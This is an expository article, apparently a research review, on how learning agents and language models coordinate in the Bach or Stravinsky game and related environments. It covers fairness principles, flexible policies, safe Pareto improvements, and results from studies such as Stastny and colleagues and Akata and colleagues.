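The agents usually coordinated with their training partners, despite the risk of getting stuck. With unfamiliar partners, they did about as well as players who randomize according to the mixed equilibrium. Player 1's average payoff was slightly below the 4/3 it could have guaranteed itself without any training.

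Some training runs had settled on Bach, some on Stravinsky and some on alternation, so a pair of agents from different runs could easily have incompatible habits without either choosing at random. Stastny and colleagues suggest that LOLA may also have taught the agents to punish any departure from the pattern they learned in training, in which case each agent would have punished the other for following a different pattern. They don't test this explanation separately.

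Calling this failure normative disagreement is a stretch. The researchers inferred a welfare function afterwards from the outcome each pair reached in self-play. They didn't instruct one LOLA agent to maximise total payoffs and another to equalise them. Two companies could agree about fairness, use the same algorithm with the same settings, and still get incompatible agents because their training runs started differently. This may be easier to fix than a real conflict of principles, since the companies wouldn't object to choosing one convention in advance.

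Both methods also give the agents information that real companies might lack. The exact version of LOLA calculates each update from the other agent's policy and payoffs, and the tit-for-tat agents need to know the partner's rewards even after deployment. If two utilitarian agents estimated those rewards differently, they could disagree about which concert has the higher total reward and go to different concerts despite sharing a principle.

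### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the normalised score

The same methods do much better in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of LOLA agents on it and found behaviour consistent with tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time. The pairs averaged −1.06 per round, close to the −1 for mutual cooperation, while pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98. Stastny and colleagues then mixed LOLA agents from different training runs, and all the pairs cooperated.

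The agents in the symmetric game cooperated because there was only one outcome to aim for. Mutual cooperation gives the highest total, the highest minimum and an equal split, so it is the best outcome under all four standard welfare functions. Two tit-for-tat players who have never met will both start by cooperating and then have no reason to stop. In the asymmetric game, agents can be just as willing to cooperate but have three different ideas of what counts as cooperation.

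It is hard to compare results across these games directly, since one has negative payoffs and the other positive ones. Stastny and colleagues also didn't want to judge every outcome by a single welfare function when the choice of function was the thing in dispute. They therefore used a *normalised score*. For each welfare function w used in the experiment, they calculated

(w(outcome) − w(disagreement)) / (highest possible w − w(disagreement))

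and kept the largest result. An outcome scores 1 if it is the best possible outcome under *any* of the functions, and 0 if it is no better than disagreement under all of them. Here is how it works in the asymmetric game with the utilitarian and inequity-averse functions, if β = 1 and we again ignore the averaging over recent rounds:

| Outcome | Utilitarian | Inequity-averse | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
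| Always Bach (4, 1) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Always Stravinsky (2, 2) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half and half (3, 1.5) | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Mixed equilibrium (1.33, 0.67) | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Always a mismatch (0, 0) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The score is deliberately generous. Agents that always go to Bach get full marks even though an egalitarian would object, so a very low score can't be explained by the judge's view of fairness. But splitting the rounds equally, a compromise that maximizes the Nash function, loses a tenth of a point because that function isn't on the list.

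On this measure, cross-play usually succeeded in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the asymmetric game, scores dropped slightly when the agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. The researchers found the same pattern in two larger games in which agents collect coins. For LOLA, however, they assigned each agent a welfare function based on its behavior in self-play. This put agents that had gone to different concerts in training into different groups, which accounts for some of the gap between same-function and different-function pairs.

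The score also depends on using the right disagreement payoffs. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the paper's appendix lists −3 each for mutual defection, but the draft's payoff table lists −2. If the agents played for −2, mutual defection would score 0.5 instead of 0, and their play would look more cooperative than it was. This probably matters little here, since the agents did cooperate.

The researchers chose their training settings by how well agents performed in self-play. A company might do the same, since it can't practise against another company's unreleased agent. But it could train several agents of its own and pair them with each other. This would have revealed LOLA's problem before deployment, but not the tit-for-tat agents' problem, because the company's agents would presumably all follow its own welfare function.

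### Newer training methods

Stastny and colleagues presented these experiments at two workshops of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021. Searches have found no later study that replicates them on the repeated asymmetric game or tests a newer training method on it.

*LOQA* (2024), a later method of this kind, lists several other improvements on LOLA. COLA drops the mistaken assumption that the other agent is an ordinary learner, POLA removes LOLA's sensitivity to how a developer represents the policy, and SOS blends LOLA with a more stable method. These changes might make agents less likely to get stuck while they train together, but none of them provides a way for agents from separate training runs to settle on the same concert.

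Researchers have mostly tested the newer opponent-shaping methods on games other than Bach or Stravinsky. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applied opponent shaping to language models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Matching Pennies, Chicken and the Stag Hunt. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) reports results on the Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game.

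There is some evidence that mixing newer methods can lower scores even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) paired different shaping methods in a grid version of the game. Two agents trained with the Shaper method got about 16 points each, as did two trained with M-FOS. When a Shaper agent met an M-FOS agent, they got only about 7 and 5. So cross-play may have succeeded in Stastny and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma partly because both agents were always trained with the same algorithm.

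*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test environments for groups of learning agents, includes a grid version of Bach or Stravinsky that researchers can use to test newer methods. It comes with ready-made partners. Some always choose the same concert, and others switch every two rounds. An agent could do well with these partners by learning to follow them, but two agents that had both learned to follow would still need some way to decide where to go.

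## Flexible agents and the risk of exploitation

If two agents follow conflicting principles in the asymmetric game and cannot change them, they will go to different concerts every time. Stastny and colleagues therefore propose *norm-adaptive* policies, which have at least two principles, or norms, and a rule that picks one based on the history of play. Each norm must be picked after some possible history. For example, an agent is norm-adaptive if it goes to Bach three times and then tries Stravinsky if its partner never came, but not if it always goes to Bach.

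### Switching principles during play

Stastny and colleagues build their example from the tit-for-tat method of their earlier experiments. The developer now gives the agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one, and the agent plays as follows:

1. It starts with one function from the set, chosen at random or by preference, and follows the cooperative policy for that function.
2. If the partner seems to be following a different accepted function, the agent draws again from its set and continues with whatever it draws.
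3. If the partner is really defecting, the agent punishes it as before.

The agent checks for disagreement first so that it doesn't punish a partner for having a different idea of fairness. In the asymmetric game, only the second step has any effect, because nobody can gain by defecting from a match. The check is also based only on behaviour, so the agent gives way to both a selfish player 2 and an egalitarian one, since both want to go to Stravinsky every time.

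Stastny and colleagues paired agents with various sets of accepted welfare functions in the repeated game. The agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no function in common. Agents that drew evenly from their sets came close to the best attainable payoffs.

If one round is enough to recognise the partner's principle, two flexible agents that start at opposite concerts have a 50% chance of agreeing on each later draw. The expected delay is therefore two misses, counting the first. The draws have to be random, because two agents that both switched after every miss would never meet.

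An agent can also bias the draw in its own favour. Suppose player 1 draws the utilitarian function nine times in ten while player 2 draws evenly. They still match half the time, but nine in ten of those matches are at Bach. If player 2 then biases its draw just as heavily the other way, they match only 18 per cent of the time and need more than five draws on average to reach a match. Each agent does better by being less flexible than its partner, but both do badly if neither is very flexible.

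The paper claims that replacing a fixed agent with a flexible one, whose set of principles includes the fixed agent's principle, leaves neither player worse off. That holds if the partner is fixed. But against a flexible partner, a fixed utilitarian player 1 soon gets Bach in every round, for a payoff of 4 each time. If player 1 becomes flexible too, the pair settles on Stravinsky half the time, and player 1's expected payoff falls to 3.

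### Announcing principles before play

The same tradeoff is easier to see if the agents can talk first. In the working draft, Stastny and colleagues describe a protocol in which each agent announces the welfare functions it accepts. If the two sets overlap, the agents pick a function at random from the overlap and both follow it. Otherwise each falls back on a default policy, which is utilitarian for player 1 and inequity-averse for player 2. The draft gives these payoffs for the repeated asymmetric game:

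| | Player 2 accepts utilitarian only | Player 2 accepts inequity-averse only | Player 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 accepts utilitarian only** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 accepts inequity-averse only** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 accepts both** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both players accept both principles, their expected payoffs are (3, 1.5). This is not an equilibrium, because player 1 can get 4 by accepting only the utilitarian function, and player 2 can get 2 by accepting only the inequity-averse one. The table has four equilibria without randomisation. In two of them, both players accept the same single principle. In the other two, one player accepts only the principle it prefers and the other accepts both.

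Stastny and colleagues still think it reasonable to accept both, because an agent that does so never ends in failure. They stop there, but we can extend the analysis using only the numbers in the table.

Player 1 never does better by accepting only the inequity-averse function than by accepting both, and sometimes does worse. The same is true of player 2 and the utilitarian function. If we remove these two weakly dominated options, each player either *insists* on the principle it prefers or accepts both:

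| | Player 2 insists | Player 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 insists** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 accepts both** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

This is a game of Chicken. Each player most wants to insist while the other gives way, and the worst result for both is when both insist. Suppose player 2 insists with probability s. Player 1 expects 4(1 − s) from insisting and 2s + 3(1 − s) from accepting both, and these are equal at s = 1/3. By the same calculation for player 2, each player insists with probability 1/3 in the mixed equilibrium. The agents therefore fail to agree with probability 1/9, compared with 5/9 when they choose concerts without talking. Their expected payoffs double, from (4/3, 2/3) to (8/3, 4/3).

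That is a large gain for a simple exchange of messages, but two companies may not play the mixed equilibrium. If each thinks its rival is likely to be flexible, both will insist. The benefit to a cautious player is more dependable. By accepting both principles, player 1 gets at least 2 and player 2 gets at least 1, whatever the other announces. Without the protocol, they could guarantee themselves only 4/3 and 2/3.

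The draft's text gives the payoffs for failing to agree as (1.0, 0.3), but its table gives (0, 0), which fits the experiments in which these agents never met. With the text's figures, player 2 would insist half the time in the mixed equilibrium and player 1 five times in twelve. They would fail to agree 21 per cent of the time and expect payoffs of about (2.5, 1.29). Both players would therefore do slightly worse than with the table's figures, because they would risk failure more often when it is less harmful.

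In pure coordination games, an agent can't be exploited for being flexible. If both agents announce which of A and B they will accept, an agent that accepts both always earns the full payoff of 1.

The draft warns that having more principles complicates matters, but it can also help. Suppose we add the Nash function, which divides the rounds equally. Player 1 accepts it along with the utilitarian function, and player 2 accepts it along with the inequity-averse one. They settle on (3, 1.5), and neither gains by changing its announcement. If player 1 drops the Nash function, there is no overlap and it gets nothing. If it adds the inequity-averse function, its expected payoff falls to 2.5. The compromise is stable because it is now a principle itself, whereas before it was only the average of two others. But the old equilibria survive, and an agent that accepts only two of the principles will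 get nothing from a partner that insists on the third.

The agents may also disagree about the random draw. The protocol gives every function in the overlap the same chance, but player 1 would like more weight on the utilitarian one. Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that this creates another bargaining problem.

### How well can equilibrium policies do together?

The appendix to the published paper treats the tradeoff more generally. Stastny and colleagues take two equilibria that maximise different welfare functions, and pair player 1's policy from one with player 2's policy from the other. They claim that each player then gets at most the lower of its payoffs in the two equilibria. In the asymmetric game, that limit is 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2.

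Suppose player 1 is utilitarian and player 2 is egalitarian. Player 2's policy belongs to an equilibrium in which player 1 gets 2 per round, so player 1 can't earn more than 2 against it with any policy, including the utilitarian one. By the same reasoning, player 2 can earn at most 1 against player 1's utilitarian policy.

Every efficient outcome gives at least one player more than this. So if two agents with these principles play efficiently, at least one of them must have a policy that its partner could exploit. For example, if player 1 gives way to an egalitarian who insists on Stravinsky, the partner gets a payoff of 2. Player 1's policy then can't be part of an equilibrium in which the players always go to Bach, because player 2 would stop going there.

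However, the proof shows only that each player gets at most its payoff in the *partner's* equilibrium. This is the lower of its two payoffs if each agent follows the principle that favours its own side, but the higher if the principles are swapped. Suppose player 1 is egalitarian and goes to Stravinsky until player 2 goes to Bach, then goes to Bach forever. This policy forms an equilibrium with a partner that always goes to Stravinsky. If player 1 instead meets a utilitarian player 2 that always goes to Bach, they miscoordinate in the first round and both go to Bach in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.96, player 1 averages 3.84, above the claimed limit of 2.

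Agents may get less than the limit allows. Stastny and colleagues prove that some policies that maximise a welfare function in equilibrium punish any departure forever. Two agents that use such policies to maximise different welfare functions therefore end up punishing each other permanently, which in this game can give them payoffs of (0, 0).

### Agreement between the companies

The companies could avoid this by agreeing on a principle before they train their agents. In the working draft, Stastny and colleagues expect this to be easy in toy games but probably intractable for complex systems, where companies could implement the same principle in many incompatible ways. They suggest looking for limited forms of coordination that would provide most of the benefit.

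This remedy assumes that the companies know whom their agents will meet, and that each can trust the other to train the agent it promised. They must also agree on the principle, which is the original bargaining problem again, since player 1's company will prefer the utilitarian function. But companies have some advantages over their agents in settling it, because they can negotiate for months and may be able to sign a contract or pay compensation.

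Agents that share a principle can still fail to coordinate if they estimate the payoffs differently. For instance, a utilitarian agent that estimates player 1's payoff at Bach as 2.9 instead of 4 will go to Stravinsky while its better-informed partner goes to Bach.

Clifton (2021), in *Collaborative game specification*, proposes that agents first agree on a shared model of the game and then apply an agreed solution to it. He illustrates this with a version of Chicken in which each agent has a slightly different estimate of the payoffs. If each acts on its own estimate, they collide a quarter of the time. Under his proposal, they report their estimates and play the game given by the average, but refuse to do so if the reports are too far apart. Each agent has a reason to shade its report in its own favour, but the risk of refusal limits how much it does so. Honest agents also sometimes refuse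 each other. Clifton acknowledges that developers still have to choose among many possible equilibria when deciding how to train agents for this procedure.

### Programs that read each other

Another proposal is to let each agent's commitments depend on the other's. Suppose each company submits a program that can read the other's source code, and both submit this one: "If the other program is the same as this one, follow the public coin. Otherwise, go to your own side's favourite." Player 1 then expects 3 and player 2 expects 1.5. If only one company switches to a different program, it can get at most 2 as player 1 or 1 as player 2, so neither has a reason to switch.

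If the program used a coin weighted 80 to 20 towards Bach instead of a fair one, two copies of it would be just as stable. Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, prove a folk theorem for such commitments. Like patience in a repeated game, these commitments can enforce any efficient division of the asymmetric game, but they do not determine which one the agents reach. The result assumes that the agents can verify each other's commitments and, because it allows for private information, that they can prove what they disclose.

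Even perfectly readable programs can fail to coordinate. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting. Each principal thinks the other has probably submitted a program that gives in to unconditional demands, so each submits an unconditional demand and the meeting doesn't happen. The same could happen here if each company expected the other's program to give in.

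In that model, both companies submit their programs at the same time. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* drops this assumption, so each agent must also decide when to commit and how much to learn about the other agent before committing.

### Renegotiating a mismatch

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the way agents bargain that leaves no player worse off, and sometimes makes one better off, however they would have bargained otherwise. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) explains that this is attractive because we can sometimes tell that one game will turn out better than another without knowing which equilibrium the players would reach in either. DiGiovanni points out in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that the players don't have to agree about fairness either, but that they may still not adopt such a change, for instance because one of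 them has already locked in a commitment that rules it out.

DiGiovanni and colleagues construct these improvements by giving each program a default and a procedure for renegotiation. If the defaults lead to a match, nothing changes. If they lead to a mismatch, the programs look for a replacement that both accept. In Bach or Stravinsky, they could toss a coin to choose the concert, but player 1 would prefer to replace every mismatch with Bach and player 2 with Stravinsky, so the players again have to choose among several improvements.

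To get around this problem, each program announces a *set* of replacements, much as in the working draft's protocol. The sets can depend on the other program, because a program that accepts more outcomes unconditionally may lose a better deal. Likewise, in the protocol's table, player 1's payoff against a flexible partner falls from 4 to 3 when player 1 also accepts the inequity-averse function.

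DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, each player can safely accept enough to guarantee both players their lowest efficient payoffs. In the asymmetric game, these are 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. After a mismatch, player 1 accepts any outcome that gives it at least 2 and player 2 exactly 1. Player 2 accepts any outcome that gives it at least 1 and player 1 exactly 2. The only outcome both accept is (2, 1), which they could reach by spending a third of their rounds at each concert and mismatching in the rest. This is much better than nothing, but its total of 3 is well short of the 4 or 5 they would get from a match. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that players will not always have a reason to go further.

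The guarantee assumes that the programs can read each other exactly and that neither side punishes the other for being willing to renegotiate. It also takes each player's beliefs about the other's default as given, which I think is the most doubtful assumption. Suppose both companies know that failure in the announcement protocol will now give them (2, 1) instead of (0, 0). Insisting is then never worse than accepting both principles, and it is better against a flexible partner. If both insist, they get (2, 1), less than the (8/3, 4/3) they would expect from the mixed equilibrium without the guarantee.

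A related scheme faces the same difficulty. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) consider players who can credibly reveal what they would have done by default and jointly commit to a response. They prove that a safe improvement exists whenever some outcome is inefficient after removing strictly dominated actions. Bach or Stravinsky meets this condition because its mismatches are inefficient. But a company that knows a coin toss will settle any mismatch has less reason to train an agent that gives way.

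### Token games, payments and bets

One way to avoid changing the players' incentives is to replace the game with another that has the same strategic structure. In a *token game*, the players agree in advance what they will do for each pair of answers, and then each writes down "Bach" or "Stravinsky". If each player's new payoffs are a rescaled and shifted version of the old ones, the players should write down whatever they would have chosen originally. The change is a safe improvement if it never lowers a payoff and sometimes raises one.

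By itself, this doesn't help in Bach or Stravinsky. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) explain in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that if a game has two different Pareto-optimal outcomes, a safe improvement must leave both unchanged, because it can't raise one player's payoff there without lowering the other's. In the asymmetric game, player 1's payoffs of 4 and 2 must therefore stay the same. A rescaling that keeps two different numbers fixed changes nothing, so the payoff for a mismatch stays at zero. The same is true of the symmetric and extreme games, and letting players destroy some of their own payoff makes no difference.

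Payments between the players do help in the asymmetric game. From the theorem in the 2026 paper, we can work out the best available token game:

| What the players write | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both write Bach | 4, 1 | 4, 1 | Go to Bach |
| Both write Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 3, 2 | Go to Bach, and player 1 pays player 2 one point |
| Different concerts | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | Go to Bach two times in five, and player 2 hands over its payoff |

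Each of player 1's payoffs is now half its old value plus 2, and player 2's payoffs have not changed. In the mixed equilibrium, player 1 now expects 8/3 instead of 4/3, and player 2 still expects 2/3, so player 2 has no reason to object or to sign up. Player 1 can't promise player 2 a fixed fee, because player 1 would then be worse off whenever both wrote Bach.

No payments of this kind work in the symmetric game, where both matches already have the highest possible total, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld add an outside bettor. The players commit to going to a concert together whatever they write down. They then make payments so that each ends up with what the written answers would have earned it in the original game, and they give any surplus to the bettor. The bettor pays for this surplus in advance, and the players split that payment equally.

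In the symmetric game, the surplus is 5 when the players write down different concerts and zero when they write down the same one. A bettor who expects the mixed equilibrium gives a mismatch a probability of 13/25, so the bet is worth 2.6. Each player receives 1.3 on top of its usual 1.2, for a total of 2.5.

The scheme requires binding commitments and payments that arrive in full. The bettor must have no influence on play, the players must not have made other commitments before the sale, and the price must not affect how they expect each other to play. A fair coin would give the same payoff more simply, but a player that is sure of getting its favourite concert would refuse it, since it expects 3 without the coin and 2.5 with it. That player can accept the bet because it keeps whatever it would have won and also gets its share of the price.

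## The same conflict in larger environments

In the matrix game, an agent chooses its option in a single move, and its partner can immediately see whether they matched. An AI agent negotiating a supply contract would take many steps to reach an agreement, and could often profit by secretly acting against its partner. Researchers have built several larger games that keep the conflict over which agreement to reach and add some of these complications.

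### Coins that need two players

In the original Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a grid and pick up coins. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Stastny and colleagues point out in their working draft that the game has only one cooperative outcome, in which each player takes only coins of its own colour, so the players have nothing to bargain over.

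For the published paper, Stastny and colleagues designed an *asymmetric bargaining Coin Game* in which two kinds of coin appear at once. To collect a Cooperation coin, both players must step onto it at the same time. A player can collect a Disagreement coin of their own colour without the other's help. The players earn the highest total by always collecting Cooperation coins, but this benefits one of them more than the other. Under a principle that also values equality, the less favoured player may sometimes take a Disagreement coin.

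Some made-up values show how the principles differ. Suppose a Cooperation coin pays 4 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, a Disagreement coin pays 3 to player 2, and the players collect one or the other each turn. If player 2 takes the Disagreement coin in a fraction f of turns, player 1 averages 4 − 4f and player 2 averages 1 + 2f. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the four standard welfare functions recommend:

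| Welfare function | Share of turns with a Disagreement coin | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0 | 4, 1 |
| Nash | 1/4 | 3, 1.5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 2/5 | 2.4, 1.8 |
| Egalitarian | 1/2 | 2, 2 |

These payoffs lie on the same line as in the asymmetric matrix game, but the line continues past (2, 2) to (0, 3), where player 2 takes every Disagreement coin. This raises player 2's highest possible payoff from 2 to 3, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky function gives player 2 more than the Nash function does.

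More importantly, player 2 can gain by breaking an agreement, which it can't do in the matrix game. If the players have agreed to collect only Cooperation coins, player 2 gets 3 instead of 1 each time it takes a Disagreement coin.

### When fairness looks like cheating

Stastny and colleagues trained tit-for-tat agents on this game with the utilitarian and inequity-averse functions, and also tested the adaptive version that accepts both. The table gives the normalised scores of separately trained pairs, where 1 is the best possible outcome under at least one of the two functions:

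| | Second agent: utilitarian | Second agent: inequity-averse | Second agent: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent: utilitarian** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **First agent: inequity-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **First agent: both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A utilitarian first agent and an inequity-averse second agent almost completely failed to cooperate, scoring 0.12. When the agents swapped principles, they scored 0.92, higher than two utilitarian agents did. In the matrix game, the same two principles led to payoffs of zero regardless of which player held which principle.

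The researchers don't explain why the results in the table are so lopsided, but they report that their agents classified some of a partner's moves as defection and punished the partner for them, when it was only following a different impartial principle. This would explain the lopsided results if the first agent is the one that Cooperation coins favour.

With the made-up values, a utilitarian player 1 expects its partner to collect a Cooperation coin and get 1. An inequity-averse player 2 sometimes takes a Disagreement coin and gets 3 instead. The tit-for-tat mechanism records a gain of 2 each time, and the total eventually passes the threshold at which player 1 punishes. If the players swap principles, player 1 expects player 2 to take some Disagreement coins, but player 2 keeps going to the Cooperation coin, where it can get at most 1. Player 1 then records a loss for its partner and does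 not punish it.

An agent can punish its partner severely in this game by refusing to pick up its own coin, which keeps the partner from collecting anything. A score of 0 means perfect punishment, which leaves both players with nothing, so a score of 0.12 suggests that punishment stopped most of the collecting.

The flexible agents' scores fit this explanation. If the utilitarian first agent also accepts the inequity-averse function, the score rises from 0.12 to 0.91. If the second agent is flexible instead, the score rises only to 0.69. A flexible first agent checks for a difference in principle before it punishes, whereas a flexible second agent still faces a partner that may punish it before it has switched. Switching still seems to have helped, since a second agent that chose one of its two principles by coin toss and kept it would have scored about 0.47, the average of 0.82 and 0.12.

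Stastny and colleagues say that cross-play improves significantly when at least one agent is adaptive. This is true of the pairing that failed, but there was little room for improvement elsewhere. When the first agent was inequity-averse and the second utilitarian, making the first agent adaptive lowered the score from 0.92 to 0.85. The table gives no margins of error, so this drop may be noise.

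Recognising a partner's principle is also harder here than in the matrix game. Taking a single Disagreement coin is consistent with three of the four principles in the first table, and also with greed. If player 2 follows the Nash function by taking each Disagreement coin with probability 1/4, it will still take four or more of the first ten about 22 per cent of the time. Player 1 would expect that many from a partner following the Kalai-Smorodinsky function. A selfish player 2 could take half of the coins and be mistaken for an egalitarian.

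LOLA, the training method without an explicit welfare function, had less trouble with this game because most of its training runs ended near the egalitarian outcome, which left the agents with little conflict of principle to resolve. The researchers labelled the runs slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome "utilitarian", and found little extra failure when they mixed the two groups. They also discarded runs in which neither agent learned to pick up coins competently.

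### Bach or Stravinsky on a map

In *Bach or Stravinsky in the Matrix*, the grid version in *Melting Pot 2.0*, players build up their choice of concert gradually. They walk around a map collecting Bach and Stravinsky tokens, starting with one of each. When one player fires a beam at another, each player's tokens determine a mixed strategy. For example, a player with six Bach tokens and one Stravinsky token chooses Bach with probability 6/7. Both players then receive their expected payoffs from the symmetric game and start collecting again.

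Blue players are always "Bach fans" and orange players are always "Stravinsky fans", and nothing happens when two fans of the same composer interact. In the *Repeated* version, one player of each colour meets over and over, usually more than 50 times per episode once they are trained. The *Arena* version has eight players, who can choose whom to approach. These are the payoffs from one meeting after different amounts of collecting:

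| What the players collected | Bach fan | Stravinsky fan |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Five Bach tokens each | 2.24 | 1.53 |
| Five tokens of their own favourite each | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Ten tokens of their own favourite each | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Clashes therefore vary in severity, and they get worse as both players commit more strongly. Players can't see what others have collected, but they can sometimes watch what another player is picking up and change course before they meet.

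The test partners are bots that the agents never met in training. In the two-player version, some bots always choose the same composer, either their own favourite or the other one. Some copy the agent's last choice, with some mistakes. Others alternate between the composers, switching after every meeting or after every three. An agent does best by matching a bot that never changes its choice, taking turns with one that alternates, and sticking to its own favourite with one that copies. The test with copying bots therefore rewards an agent for taking advantage of a flexible partner.

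In one eight-player test, a single agent joins seven bots that all choose Stravinsky, and it should follow them even if it prefers Bach. In the other, a single stubborn bot joins seven trained agents that have settled on a convention, and the agents should keep to their convention. An agent that always follows unfamiliar partners, or never does, would fail one of the two tests.

The earlier *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) had only three tests for this game. Two placed the agent among bots that all chose the same composer. The third placed it with copies of itself, which could expose an agent that had become too unwilling to compromise. If it has learned to always choose the composer its own role favours, a copy in the other role will choose the other composer.

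*Melting Pot 2.0* reports its scores for the game only as charts. A score of 1 usually corresponds to an agent trained directly on the test, and 0 to one that acts at random. A fairly simple learning method called ACB did best on average across all the paper's environments. Agents trained to maximise the group's payoff did worse overall than selfish ones, although they did better in several games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Searches have found no newer scores for Bach or Stravinsky.

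Because these tests use the symmetric game's payoffs, they measure whether agents can adapt to a convention and provide little information about conflicts between fairness principles. Another environment in the collection, *Allelopathic Harvest*, extends the same conflict to sixteen players. Eight prefer red berries and eight prefer green. Each player gets 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Berries ripen faster when more of the plants are the same colour.

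Under the game's ripening formula, an orchard planted entirely in red produces twice as many berries as one that is half red and half green. If everyone eats an equal share, players who prefer green do as well in the all-red orchard as in the mixed one, because they eat twice as many berries, each worth half as much to them. Players who prefer red do twice as well. Agreeing on either colour is therefore efficient, but each player would rather eat while others plant. A player who plants nothing may be holding out for the other colour or may just be leaving the work to others.

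### A shared province

*Diplomacy* is a board game in which seven European powers move armies and fleets to capture territories called supply centres. Only one can win, so no agreement can benefit all seven. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changes the scoring to make such agreements possible. Each winter, a player earns one point for every supply centre it controls and loses one for every military unit it keeps. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to maximise its own points.

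Disarming is therefore profitable but leaves a player's supply centres undefended. On a small board with at least six players, each with a home centre and a neutral one next to it, Mukobi and colleagues construct equilibria in which all players occupy their neutral centres and then disband their units. A player that breaks the agreement loses its centres to the others. Disarming earlier is better for everyone, but disarming exactly two years before the end may not be stable, because the others might not have time to retaliate.

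To create a bargaining problem, the researchers add a seventh player whose home borders a neutral province next to another player's home, so two players now want the same province. In one equilibrium the first player takes it, and in another the second does. In both, everyone disarms in the first winter, and both are Pareto-optimal. The player with the province has two centres and no units, so it earns 2 points a year, while its neighbour earns 1.

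We can work out roughly what happens if they don't agree. Under the usual rules of Diplomacy, two equally strong units that try to enter the same province block each other. If the two players try every year, each has one centre and one unit and earns nothing. If the other five stay out of it, the yearly payoffs are:

| | Player 2 claims the province | Player 2 stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 claims the province** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
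| **Player 1 stays at home** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Unlike in Bach or Stravinsky, a player who gives way is sure of getting 1, so two players who both give way lose much less than two who both insist. Other players can make a conflict worse. If they believe the province belongs to player 1, they may treat player 2's claim as a breach of the agreement and take player 2's home centre as well.

If one player kept the province for all ten years, it would earn 20 points and its neighbour 10. If it handed the province over after five years, the totals would be 15 and 14, because the neighbour would lose a point that winter by building a unit to occupy it. The utilitarian function is higher when one player keeps the province, with a total of 30 instead of 29, while the egalitarian and Nash functions are higher with the handover. The players therefore face a conflict of principle even though their positions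 started out symmetric. The handover also requires the owner to trust a neighbour that has just built a new unit.

Mukobi and colleagues proved their result only for the small board. They conjecture that similar conflicts arise on the real map, for instance among Austria, Russia, Turkey and Italy over Serbia, Rumania, Bulgaria and Greece.

### What the matrix game leaves out

Neither the matrix game nor the Coin Game includes hidden payoffs. Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that real companies may have different simulators and reasons to hide their preferences. With the made-up coin values, player 2 could claim that a Disagreement coin was worth 6 to it instead of 3. A utilitarian player 1 would then compare a total of 6 with the 5 from a Cooperation coin and let player 2 take the Disagreement coin every time, raising player 2's true payoff from 1 to 3. If player 1 instead thought the coin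 was worth only half a point to player 2, it would never record a gain to player 2 from taking it, and could miss real cheating.

The matrix game experiments also gave the agents very few agreements to choose from. Two adaptive agents that each pick at random from the same ten welfare functions will match only one time in ten. In a game like the Coin Game, an agent may have to keep each choice for many turns before its partner can recognise it. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to discuss which principle to use, for example by debating the properties that distinguish the bargaining solutions.

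The matrix game also leaves out gains from defection. When partners can gain by defecting, an agent that never punishes departures from its own principle of fairness can be exploited. But if it punishes every departure, it may end up in conflict with a partner that was trying to be fair.

But larger environments can also make agreement easier. A player that sees its partner walking towards a coin can follow it, and one that has collected the wrong tokens can go back for others before the two players meet. This may partly explain why one of the mismatched pairs in the Coin Game scored 0.92.

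## How language models play the game

Stastny and colleagues had to train their agents on the game before testing them. A large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text, can play without training on the game. A researcher describes the payoffs in a *prompt*, the text the model receives, and asks the model to choose an option.

### GPT-4 and a partner who takes turns

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and four other models, all now several generations old. If both players chose the same option, the one who preferred it received 10 and the other received 7. If they chose different options, both received nothing. Before each choice, the prompt stated that the game would last ten rounds and listed the results of earlier rounds. It labeled the options with letters such as J and F instead of the names of events.

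The researchers also wrote simple programs for the models to play against. One alternated between the two options, whatever GPT-4 did, because people often settle into turn-taking in this game. GPT-4 chose its preferred option in all ten rounds, so it matched this partner only half the time. It kept choosing that option when the researchers relabelled or reordered the options, paid in dollars or coins, or described the game as a cooking competition.

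GPT-4 could recognise the pattern but didn't use it when making its own choices. When asked to predict its partner's next choice, it was right from round 5 onwards. When shown the same history as a game between two other players, it was right from round 3.
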